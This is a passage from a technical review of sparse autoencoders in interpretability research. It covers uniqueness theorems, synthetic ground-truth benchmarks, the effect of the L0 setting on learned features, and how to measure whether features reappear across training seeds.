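Adding a third feature removes the ambiguity, even if features never fire alone. Suppose the true directions are the three axes of ordinary space, exactly two features are active at a time, and every pair occurs. The activations then fill parts of three planes. A rival dictionary with three directions has only three pairs to cover these planes, so each pair must span a different one. Each rival direction belongs to two pairs, so it lies in two of the planes, which meet along the axis of a true feature. The rival dictionary must therefore match the true one, except that its directions may be reordered, rescaled or flipped.

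Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version of this. Their main assumption is the spark condition. If $f$ and $f'$ are lists of feature values with at most k nonzero entries each, and $A$ is the true dictionary, then

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' .$$

The spark condition means that two different sparse descriptions never produce the same activation. A dictionary of random directions almost certainly satisfies it if the activations have at least 2k dimensions, even when there are many more features than dimensions. Given the spark condition and enough suitable data, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly with k active features has the same directions, up to order and scale. The proof intersects subspaces, much like the argument with three planes, and requires k to be smaller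 than the number of features. In the two-dimensional example, k and the number of features are both 2, which is why the rival pair could exist.

Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs. Two such SAEs must learn the same dictionary if they always use k features, have almost no error on sufficiently varied data, and have encoders that invert their decoders. This is the best theoretical argument that a low error determines the features, so its assumptions are worth examining closely.

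### How real SAEs depart from the assumptions

TopK fixes the number of active features in the SAE, but the theorem also requires every activation to be a sum of at most k true features. Nobody knows how many true features make up an activation in a language model, and the number probably varies from token to token. The theorem doesn't cover SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Song and colleagues say that extending it to them would take new techniques.

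The error of a real SAE is also far from zero. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of them active, on Pythia-160M. On activations scaled to length 1, its mean squared error was 0.166, about a sixth of their squared length.

The demand for varied data seems impossible to meet when there are many features. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 random samples from every possible combination of k features. With 16 features and three active, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 samples are enough. With 4,096 features and 40 active, the requirement is about 10^98 samples, far more than the 512 million tokens Nelson and colleagues trained on.

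These sample counts are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments that succeeded with less data. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that a number of samples proportional to n log n is enough to recover n features in n dimensions, if there is no noise and each feature fires independently and rarely enough. They count how many samples each feature is active on, instead of how many features are active on each sample. The rival pair in the plane does badly by that count because both of its features are active on every nonzero activation. This result does not cover most SAEs, because they have more features than dimensions.

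The kind of variety probably matters more than the amount. If two features always fire together, no quantity of data can separate them. A milder dependence causes trouble too. Suppose that a feature for food points along (1, 0), one for potatoes points along (0, 1), and any text about potatoes also activates the food feature. Peng and colleagues give an identity which, for this case, allows the rewriting

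$$p\,(1,\,0) + q\,(0,\,1) = (p+2q)\,(1,\,0) + q\,(-2,\,1).$$

The new potato direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the old one, so the two do not match. Yet both descriptions reconstruct the data exactly, and their features are active on the same tokens, so counting active features cannot distinguish them. The L1 penalty rules out this rewriting, but it doesn't necessarily lead to the true description. If food is always at least as strong as potatoes, replacing the potato direction with (1, 1) gives a lower penalty than the true pair. Peng and colleagues conclude that directions are not strictly unique when features form a hierarchy, although the pattern of when each feature is active may be unique.

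Song and colleagues' last condition is that decoding any list of at most k feature values and encoding the result returns the original list. They prove that this implies the spark condition. If two different such lists decoded to the same activation, the encoder could return at most one of them, because it gives only one output for each activation. The condition would then fail for the other list.

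The argument from zero training error to this property also assumes that every possible sparse list occurs as the code of some training activation, which no finite dataset can satisfy. An evaluator can still test the encoder directly by making up sparse lists, decoding them and measuring how well the encoder recovers them.

When the condition fails, even a fixed dictionary leaves the features ambiguous. Add the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the two true directions in the plane. The activation (1.6, 0.8) is then

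$$1.6\,(1,\,0) + 0.8\,(0,\,1) \quad\text{or}\quad 1\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8).$$

Two SAEs could share all three directions, reconstruct without error, and still activate different features for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly concludes that exact reconstruction with a correct dictionary does not guarantee the right feature values.

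Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds and paired up their features. The paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but on a given token, only about 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. This mismatch may arise partly because finding the best sparse description is a hard search problem, and an SAE's encoder does little more than multiply by a matrix and discard small values.

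### Dictionaries of the wrong size

The uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of equal size because a larger dictionary can reconstruct the same data with different directions. In the three-plane example, a dictionary with six directions could give each plane its own skewed pair, at −60 and 100 degrees within that plane, and reconstruct everything exactly with two active features. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, so an SAE's dictionary is almost certainly the wrong size.

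Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hiding Data Helps* that, when data contain random noise, a dictionary sufficiently larger than the true one can have a lower error and still miss the true features. The dictionary in their proof contains directions close to every combination of two true features, so with k active features it can imitate almost any sum of 2k true ones. Only k of those are needed to represent the signal, so the rest can fit the noise. Unlimited data, a stronger signal or a perfect training algorithm would not fix this.

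The result shows that the dictionary with the lowest error need not be the true one, but it is less alarming for SAEs than it sounds. The rival dictionary's size must be of the order of the number of dimensions times the square of the number of true features. With 1,000 true features in 100 dimensions, that is 100 million directions, up to a constant factor. The rival's guaranteed distance from the true features is also only of the order of the noise variance, so with little noise it may be nearly right.

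Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to hide some entries of each data vector, find the sparse description from the visible entries, and score it only on the hidden ones. Fitting the noise in the visible entries does not improve this score, because the noise in the hidden entries is independent of it. In their experiments, this method recovered the true features better than ordinary training did, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. But the part of a language model's activations that an SAE leaves unexplained is not independent noise, so the remedy may not work there.

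Dictionaries that are too small are probably the more common case, and the theory is kinder to them. Peng and colleagues call their result the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the probability that true feature i is active on a token, with features in order of frequency. A dictionary with m features recovers feature i if

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where C depends on how close the recovery has to be, but not on m. The sum is the total frequency of all the features for which the dictionary has no room. Recovery here means that some learned feature both points in nearly the right direction and is active on nearly the right tokens.

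If frequencies fall as 1/i², the sum is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers about the first √(m/C) features. For a dictionary of 10,000, it covers about 100 features if C is 1 and about 10 if C is 100. It covers fewer when frequencies fall more slowly. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations and suspect that the bound is loose.

The proof resembles the argument with planes. If a dictionary accurately reconstructs the activations built from some set of true features, then a set of its learned features must span almost the same subspace, and intersecting such subspaces isolates single features. The proof assumes that the activations really are sparse sums, that the SAE uses the right k, that any two features sometimes occur apart, and that feature strengths vary without gaps. It also assumes that the SAE's error is within a constant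 factor of the lowest possible for its size. A low error doesn't establish this last condition, because a large SAE could fail it with a smaller error than a small SAE that meets it. Nobody can compute how far an SAE's error is from the lowest possible for a real model.

### Training can get stuck

All these theorems assume a well-fitting dictionary. Hillar and Sommer left open whether training would find one. The loss is non-convex, so it can have local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

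*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case that can be illustrated with numbers. The true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally common and never active together, and the SAE has two learned features and k = 1. If the initial weights make the first learned feature respond more strongly than the second to both true features, the second is never active, so training never updates it. At best, the first becomes a compromise such as (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on every token. The correct solution has no error, but no small adjustment leads towards it.

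Tang and colleagues prove that such traps also exist for larger dictionaries, assuming features are so rare that they almost always fire alone. In practice, researchers reduce the problem by reviving features that have stopped firing, and an evaluator can easily count these dead features.

A low error does not rule out such traps, because mistakes about rare features barely change the average error. Different initial weights could lead to different compromises between rare features with almost identical overall scores.

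Some algorithms have better guarantees. Spielman and colleagues designed one that provably finds the true dictionary with high probability, if there are as many features as dimensions and at most around the square root of that number are active at once. SAE training gives up such guarantees to scale to billions of tokens.

### Concepts that fill a plane

So far each true feature has been a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week form smooth curved shapes. The days of the week form a cycle. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from one day to the next, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the shape appears to affect what the model does.

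A concept's values might lie evenly around a circle in a plane. Because feature values can't be negative, an SAE needs at least three directions to reconstruct the whole circle, for example at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, so two active features are enough to reconstruct it exactly. Directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees work equally well. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so two runs that learned these sets would have no matching features.

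The L1 penalty is also the same in both cases, since the feature values sum to 1.65 on average for a circle of radius 1. More data or better training would not resolve the ambiguity, because the concept has no preferred directions. An SAE with more features can also divide the circle into many short arcs, each with its own feature, but the boundaries between arcs are just as arbitrary.

The data may determine the plane. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder can rebuild a concept from a group of features alone if the group spans the concept's subspace, the error is low, and no two features in the dictionary are too similar. They assume that such a group exists, and real encoders are not ideal. In their experiments, SAEs often mixed features that span the whole shape with features for small parts of it.

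Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why dictionaries differ between runs. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much of the difference it accounts for. Peng and colleagues instead think that ordinary one-directional features can produce the same curves if their activity is correlated. They recovered the curves for dates and colours from small sets of SAE features. If they are right, those concepts do have preferred directions.

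### How low the error would have to be

Nelson and colleagues prove a version of uniqueness that tolerates some error. Two SAEs must learn nearly the same directions and nearly the same feature values if both have low error and both meet three further conditions:

- Features that occur on the same token, or on two randomly chosen tokens, must not nearly cancel one another. The rival pair in the plane fails badly here, since it needs feature values above 3 to build an activation as short as (1, 1).
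- For every feature there must be pairs of tokens that have only that feature in common, and any two features must sometimes occur apart. This is much weaker than requiring every combination.
- The strengths of the active features must vary freely enough to fill out the subspace that the features span.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the error does. The theorem doesn't specify how low the error must be in a particular case, so we can't use it to certify an SAE with an error of 0.15.

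Their experiments suggest that such errors are well outside the range where the guarantee helps. They compared four designs, each with several seeds, on Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. AbsTopK allows negative feature values. iSAE adds a penalty on features that nearly cancel, and iSAE-ME also has an encoder that refines its output in five steps. Similarity is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between features from two runs after the best one-to-one pairing.

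| Design | Error, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Error, DINOv2 | Similarity, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.191 | 0.807 |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.836 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.235 | 0.862 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.237 | 0.846 |

In both models, the design with the lowest error had the least similar dictionaries. On noiseless synthetic data, by contrast, iSAE-ME reached an error of 0.001 and a similarity of 0.999. Four designs are too few to establish that lower error makes features less stable, and Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to the training of the more complex encoder. But for errors between 0.15 and 0.24, a lower error did not indicate more reproducible features.

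Nelson and colleagues' theorem also requires its error bound to hold for almost every activation, whereas evaluators report explained variance, which is an average. Peng and colleagues' result works with an average error, but it guarantees recovery of only the most frequent features. A good average score therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has recovered a rare feature, even if every other assumption holds. For a frequent feature, a good score supports the learned direction only if the activations are sparse sums of single directions, the SAE uses about the right number of them, and training has come close to the best possible dictionary of its size.

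## Tests on synthetic data where the true features are known

Researchers build synthetic activations from known directions, so they can check directly whether an SAE with low reconstruction error has found the true features. In several such tests, SAEs explained most of the variance but found few of the true features. Stability across seeds tracked how many true features the SAEs found more closely than explained variance did, but it can be low even for a dictionary full of correct features.

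### Building the data and scoring recovery

Most of the tests build activations as the sparse sums of the superposition hypothesis:

$$x = \sum_{i} b_i\, c_i\, f_i .$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of true feature i, $b_i$ is 1 on samples where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere, and $c_i$ is the feature's strength. The researcher usually draws the directions at random. The researcher also chooses the number of features and dimensions, how often each feature is active, and which features tend to occur together, and these choices determine how hard the test is.

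There are two common ways to score ground-truth recovery. Korznikov and colleagues take each true feature, find the learned feature with the highest cosine similarity to it, and count the true feature as recovered if the similarity is above 0.8. Song and colleagues instead pair true and learned features one to one, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and report the average:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert\cos(d_i, f_j)\rvert ,$$

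where $d_i$ is a learned direction and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. The same formula applied to two learned dictionaries gives PW-MCC, their measure of stability.

The choice of matching method can change the score. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE has learned one direction halfway between them and another along (0, 1). The halfway direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with both true features, so the first method counts both as recovered. One-to-one pairing must also use (0, 1), which lowers the average similarity to 0.77. But because GT-MCC averages over the smaller dictionary, an SAE with 4,096 features could score a perfect 1 on data with 16,384 true features while missing three quarters of them.

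Both scores compare only directions. To test activity, a researcher can treat each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles and compute its F1 score, which is high only if the detector raises few false alarms and misses few cases. Direction and activity don't always improve together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a comparison in which directions and activity were best at different L0 values.

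### High explained variance with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features. These features were active independently of one another, with 20 active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 learned features and a target L0 of 20, so the wrong size or sparsity could not explain a failure.

In one version of the test, every feature was active on 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

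In the other version, features were active in anywhere from about one sample in 316,000 to one in 16, which is closer to what researchers see in real SAEs. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rare features barely affect the average error, so one would expect SAEs to miss them. But rarity can't explain the results of the first version, where all features were equally common.

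Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. That may be right, but the number of active true features varied from sample to sample, which might have favored BatchTopK, since it allows for that variation and TopK does not. They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simple set-up, because on real activations TopK SAEs with some weights frozen at random values were competitive with fully trained ones.

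They argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since real features are correlated. But their data are probably harder than real activations in one respect, because real models have far more dimensions, so their features can overlap less. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, ignoring sign, so twenty active features produce a lot of interference. Even with the true dictionary, an encoder that only took dot products would give dozens of absent features a higher value than a typical active one.

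A better encoder can help with this problem. In tests on synthetic data with 3,072 to 12,288 true features, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) recovered the feature values better by solving for them separately for each sample, with the dictionary held fixed.

The older ReLU design with an L1 penalty has also failed such a test. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built 64-dimensional activations from 256 true features, some of which could be active only when a partner feature was. None of 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. Full recovery required every true feature to match a learned one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. That is very strict, but the SAEs fell far short of it. The similarity of the median true feature's best match, averaged over the runs at each setting, ranged from 0.47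 to 0.73.

Plascencia doubled the training length for the best setting with 256 learned features, but the median similarity only rose from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the more usual way on small batches, also failed to achieve full recovery.

The near-perfect reconstructions are less impressive than they sound, because the SAEs were hardly sparse. The data had at most eight active features per sample on average, while the SAEs had at least 75, counting even very small activations. With more active features than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything. An evaluator who checked L0 would have noticed this. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, L0 was correct, so checking it would not have revealed a problem.

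### A larger test with correlated features

To make such tests more realistic, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard dataset with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Some 10,880 of the features form a hierarchy of 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together, and a feature activates more strongly when its parent does. Random correlations also make some features more likely to occur together. The most common features are active on up to 40% of samples, and the rarest on about one in 2,000.

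A typical true feature has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as close together in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They recommend using SAEs with only 4,096 features, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model.

Researchers trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, in both direction and activity, but had poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but recovered the features poorly.

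A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its active features one at a time. It finds the learned direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that part, finds the best direction for the remainder, and repeats this k times. This method is more flexible than an ordinary encoder, which chooses all features at once, but it also makes it easier to fit a remainder with a direction that overlaps with it only by chance.

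To test this explanation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the true features overlap more. More overlap lowered the explained variance of the other designs, but raised it for Matching Pursuit even as its recovery of the true features got worse. This is good evidence that the extra explained variance came from accidental overlaps between features.

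The best SAEs detected the true features less accurately than supervised probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers. Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while the probes averaged 0.974. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the probes covered the 4,096 most common true features, while the SAE score averaged over whichever true features its learned features most resembled. But the probes were linear too, so the activations contained the information needed for better detection. Raising L0 didn't close the gap, because it made the SAEs miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

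Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same data and got a different ranking. In the table, recovery is the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned feature.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 20 | Recovery, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Recovery, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.644 | 94.7% | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.441 | 88.9% | 0.499 |
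| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.322 | 89.1% | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.309 | 84.0% | 0.375 |

Matryoshka recovers the true features worst here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of their five designs, which did not include plain TopK. The two teams scored recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a modified training loss that left fewer of the Matryoshka SAE's features inactive. Either difference could affect the rankings, so it is too early to say which design recovers true features best.

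In the table, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery at an L0 of 20, so explained variance can rank designs correctly on some data. A high value still doesn't mean high recovery. At an L0 of 100, BatchTopK explains 89.1% of the variance but has a recovery of only 0.489.

### Why a wrong L0 produces wrong features

Setting L0 too low can make the true dictionary a worse solution than a false one. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 1. Only the first is active on 40% of samples, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The true L0, the average number of active features per sample, is 1.2, but the SAE is allowed to use only one learned feature per sample.

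With the true dictionary, the SAE has to leave out one feature whenever both are active, which costs a squared error of 1. Its average error is 0.4. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) has no error at all, because its second direction represents the sum of the two features:

$$1.41\,(0.71,\,0.71) \approx (1,\,1).$$

Training would therefore move away from the true second feature and towards the mixture. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a similar two-feature case that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so small changes to the true directions can reduce the error.

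Experiments showed the same effect. One used five features, with two active on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the other four. The SAE started at the exact true solution, but with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution, and the other four learned features each mixed in a little of the correlated feature. When that feature tended not to occur with the others, they mixed in a little of its opposite. When there was no correlation, the learned features did not mix.

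A larger experiment used 50 orthogonal true features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features, while one with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together, which affected every feature it learned. The second SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true dictionary and was also limited to an L0 of 5. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore favor the incorrect SAE.

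An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many features remained correct. An SAE whose L0 started too high and was lowered gradually to 11 during training still found the true features, but one whose L0 started too low did not fully recover, probably because it was already in a local minimum.

For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking how similar the directions within one dictionary are. Learned features that share parts of the same true features will be more alike, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs should be lowest near the right L0. In the experiment with 50 features, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value were also the best at sparse probing, a test of how well a few features can identify a labelled concept. Many public SAEs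 have an L0 below 100, so they may contain many mixtures.

I would use this measure to reject an L0 that is clearly too low, but not to choose an exact value. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may also be no single best L0, since the same value can be too low for some features and too high for others.

### Does stability track recovery?

Researchers can also use synthetic data to test whether features that recur in a new training run are more likely to be true. In Song and colleagues' simplest experiment, each activation had eight dimensions and was the sum of exactly three of 16 true features. They trained TopK and standard SAEs, each with 16 learned features, from five seeds. Recovery reached 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard design. For both designs, stability rose and fell with recovery during training and ended close to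 the final recovery value.

The TopK result is what we would expect from the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries. The comparison with the standard SAE is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. First, Song and colleagues drew feature strengths from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. An SAE with a ReLU needs two opposite learned features to represent each such true feature, and 16 learned features are too few for that. Second, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after the best pairing, so the standard SAE's score of 0.63 is hardly better than chance.

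Song and colleagues then gave TopK SAEs the wrong number of features:

| Dictionary | True features | Learned features | Recovery | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about the same |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The oversized dictionary recovered the true features well but was much less stable. Song and colleagues explain that it contains several good versions of the same true feature, and different runs end up with different ones. For example, suppose there are two true features, A and B, at right angles, and each SAE learns four features. One run learns three exact copies of A and one of B, and the next learns one of A and three of B. Both runs recover the true features perfectly, but one-to-one pairing can match only one A and one B. It has to pair the other two copies of A with copies of B, at a similarity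 of 0. The stability score is therefore 0.5, even though every learned feature has an exact copy in the other run.

Recovery also averages over only the 80 learned features that best fit the truth, while stability averages over all 160, so part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 comes from the spare features. An evaluator who finds low stability in a large dictionary should check whether each feature has a close match anywhere in the other run before concluding that the features are wrong.

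Both scores are low for the undersized dictionary because 80 learned features cannot represent 800 true ones. Its recovery of 0.75 is only slightly better than chance. Song and colleagues list full settings for nearly identical runs, which had only 20 dimensions. With 800 true directions in 20 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the nearest one.

Stability can also change when recovery does not. In the undersized setting, Song and colleagues sorted the 800 true features into groups and drew each activation's features from a single group. Increasing the number of groups from one to 100 raised stability from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed near 0.74. The difference is small, but it shows that a more stable SAE has not necessarily recovered the true features any better.

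### Frequent features and rare ones

An average can hide large differences between common and rare features. Song and colleagues used ten groups of 80 true features, some groups more common than others, and 80 learned features for all of them. A group that was twice as common got about 2.5 times as many learned features. By their fitted formula, the most common group would get about 36 of the 80 and the rarest fewer than two. Recovery was also better for the common groups.

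Stability showed a similar pattern with 400,000 true features and 1,000 learned ones. Learned features that were active more often had closer matches in other runs. This relationship was weak with only 80 or 160 learned features, probably because even common groups had too few learned features to be represented well.

The sparsity limit k affects recovery here too. With 40 true features, eight active at a time, recovery was best at k = 8. It fell quickly for smaller k and more slowly for larger k, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*. But these activations had only eight dimensions, and the uniqueness theorem requires at least 16 when eight features are active, so I give more weight to the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*. When the right k is uncertain, Song and colleagues suggest using about 1.2 to 1.5 times one's best guess. They also suggest training at several values of k and looking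 for the most stable range.

### Do synthetic data assume too much?

One objection to all these tests is that the researchers assume what the tests are supposed to examine. They build activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and activations in real models may not have that structure. Some concepts seem to fill curved shapes, for example, and it isn't clear what recovering a single true direction would mean for them.

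Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that this makes SynthSAEBench a best case for SAEs. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so a design that fails when this assumption is true is unlikely to work when it is only roughly true. They conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear assumption itself.

I find the first part of this convincing, but synthetic data are a best case only with respect to the linear assumption. They can be harder than real activations in other ways, such as having more crowded features, and nobody knows the right number of features or amount of correlation for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this. They also gave their SAEs a quarter as many features as the data contained, so the SAEs could not have recovered all the features perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment avoids that problem but has much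 more crowding.

The conclusion about the bottleneck goes too far. The experiments show that current SAEs can fail even if the linear picture is true, but they are not evidence that it is true of language models, where the SAEs could fail and the linear picture could also be false.

Some results carry over from synthetic data to language models. In both, Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but learn poor features, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. This makes SynthSAEBench more credible for comparing designs, although data built on different assumptions might reproduce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing this by building synthetic data on competing assumptions, including curved shapes, and checking which data makes SAEs behave most as they do on real models.

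## Training again with new seeds and matching the features

A real SAE has no known true features to compare against, so an evaluator can train it again from a new seed and count how many features reappear. Two published results for TopK SAEs on the same small model, Pythia-160M, are closer than they look. Paulo and Belrose report that two runs shared 42% of their features, while Song and colleagues report an average similarity between runs of 0.82. The two figures measure different things, and the SAEs were trained differently.

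### What to hold fixed and what to vary

A retraining test keeps the language model, layer, SAE design, dictionary size, sparsity and training length the same and changes only the random choices. The evaluator has three of these to decide on:

- The initial weights always change. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so nothing else changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did the same with 96 SAEs for GPT-2.
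- The order of the data can change too. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the seed set both the initial weights and the order, unless they fixed the order on purpose.
- The sample of text could also change, but these teams did not test that. Song and colleagues list it among the sources of variation they left out.

Keeping the training text and its order fixed is a good way to measure how much the starting point matters, but it is too lenient a test of whether another team would find the same features. If the text repeats one licence notice thousands of times, every run may learn a feature for that notice, while runs on a new sample might not.

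It is worth checking that the seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think the shared seed probably helped another study match features between SAEs for neighbouring layers.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to count dead features. A feature that stops firing early in training stays close to its random starting direction and rarely has a match, so including dead features lowers the score, sometimes substantially. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In one version, which penalised large weights, runs shared 12.5% of all features but 22.5% of live features.

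### Pairing features that have no order

Matching starts with a table of cosine similarities that has one row for each feature of the first run and one column for each feature of the second.

As on synthetic data, the evaluator can either match each feature to its nearest neighbour or pair the features one to one for the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best such pairing exactly.

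One-to-one matching takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries because the number of operations grows with the cube of their size. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reports in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. Finding nearest neighbours requires only the similarity table, which a computer can process in blocks.

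The choice of matching method makes little difference on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. For the 50 most important features in GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points between the methods.

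Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the sign of the similarity. Song and colleagues ignore it, so two opposite directions count as identical, while Delisle and Tan keep it. Keeping it makes more sense for most SAEs because their feature values can't be negative, so features with opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways.

### One pair of dictionaries, several scores

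Suppose two runs, A and B, have learned four features each, with these cosine similarities between decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour:

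$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j).$$

The highest values in the rows are 0.95, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, so the MMCS from A to B is 0.70. The highest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.30, so the MMCS from B to A is 0.65. Some researchers average the two directions.

PW-MCC is the average similarity after the best one-to-one pairing. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total similarity of 2.50 over all four pairs, and swapping these two matches gives 2.45. The first total is higher, so PW-MCC is 2.50/4, or about 0.63. If both scores treat signs the same way, PW-MCC cannot be higher than MMCS, because no pairing can match a feature to one more similar than its nearest neighbour.

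The shared fraction is the proportion of features with a match at the usual threshold of 0.7. With nearest neighbours, A1, A2 and A3 have a match, so the fraction is 75%. With one-to-one pairing, A2 has to be paired with B2, at a similarity of 0.50, and the fraction drops to 50%. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule also requires the encoder weights to match. If the encoder similarity of A3 and B3 were 0.6, only A1 would pass, and the fraction would be 25%.

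So the same two dictionaries are 75%, 50% or 25% shared, or have an average similarity of 0.63, 0.65 or 0.70, depending on the measure. Real SAEs can show an even wider spread. For one pair of settings on MNIST, Jedryszek and Crook report a mean maximum similarity of 0.48, a nearest-neighbour match for 48% of features, and only 1.7% of features shared under the stricter rule.

All these scores describe a pair of runs. For a single feature, Gerasimov and colleagues use the reappearance rate, which is the number of other runs in which it has a match, divided by the number of other runs. Suppose run A has three more companions, and the best similarities for its four features are:

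| Feature | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Reappearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
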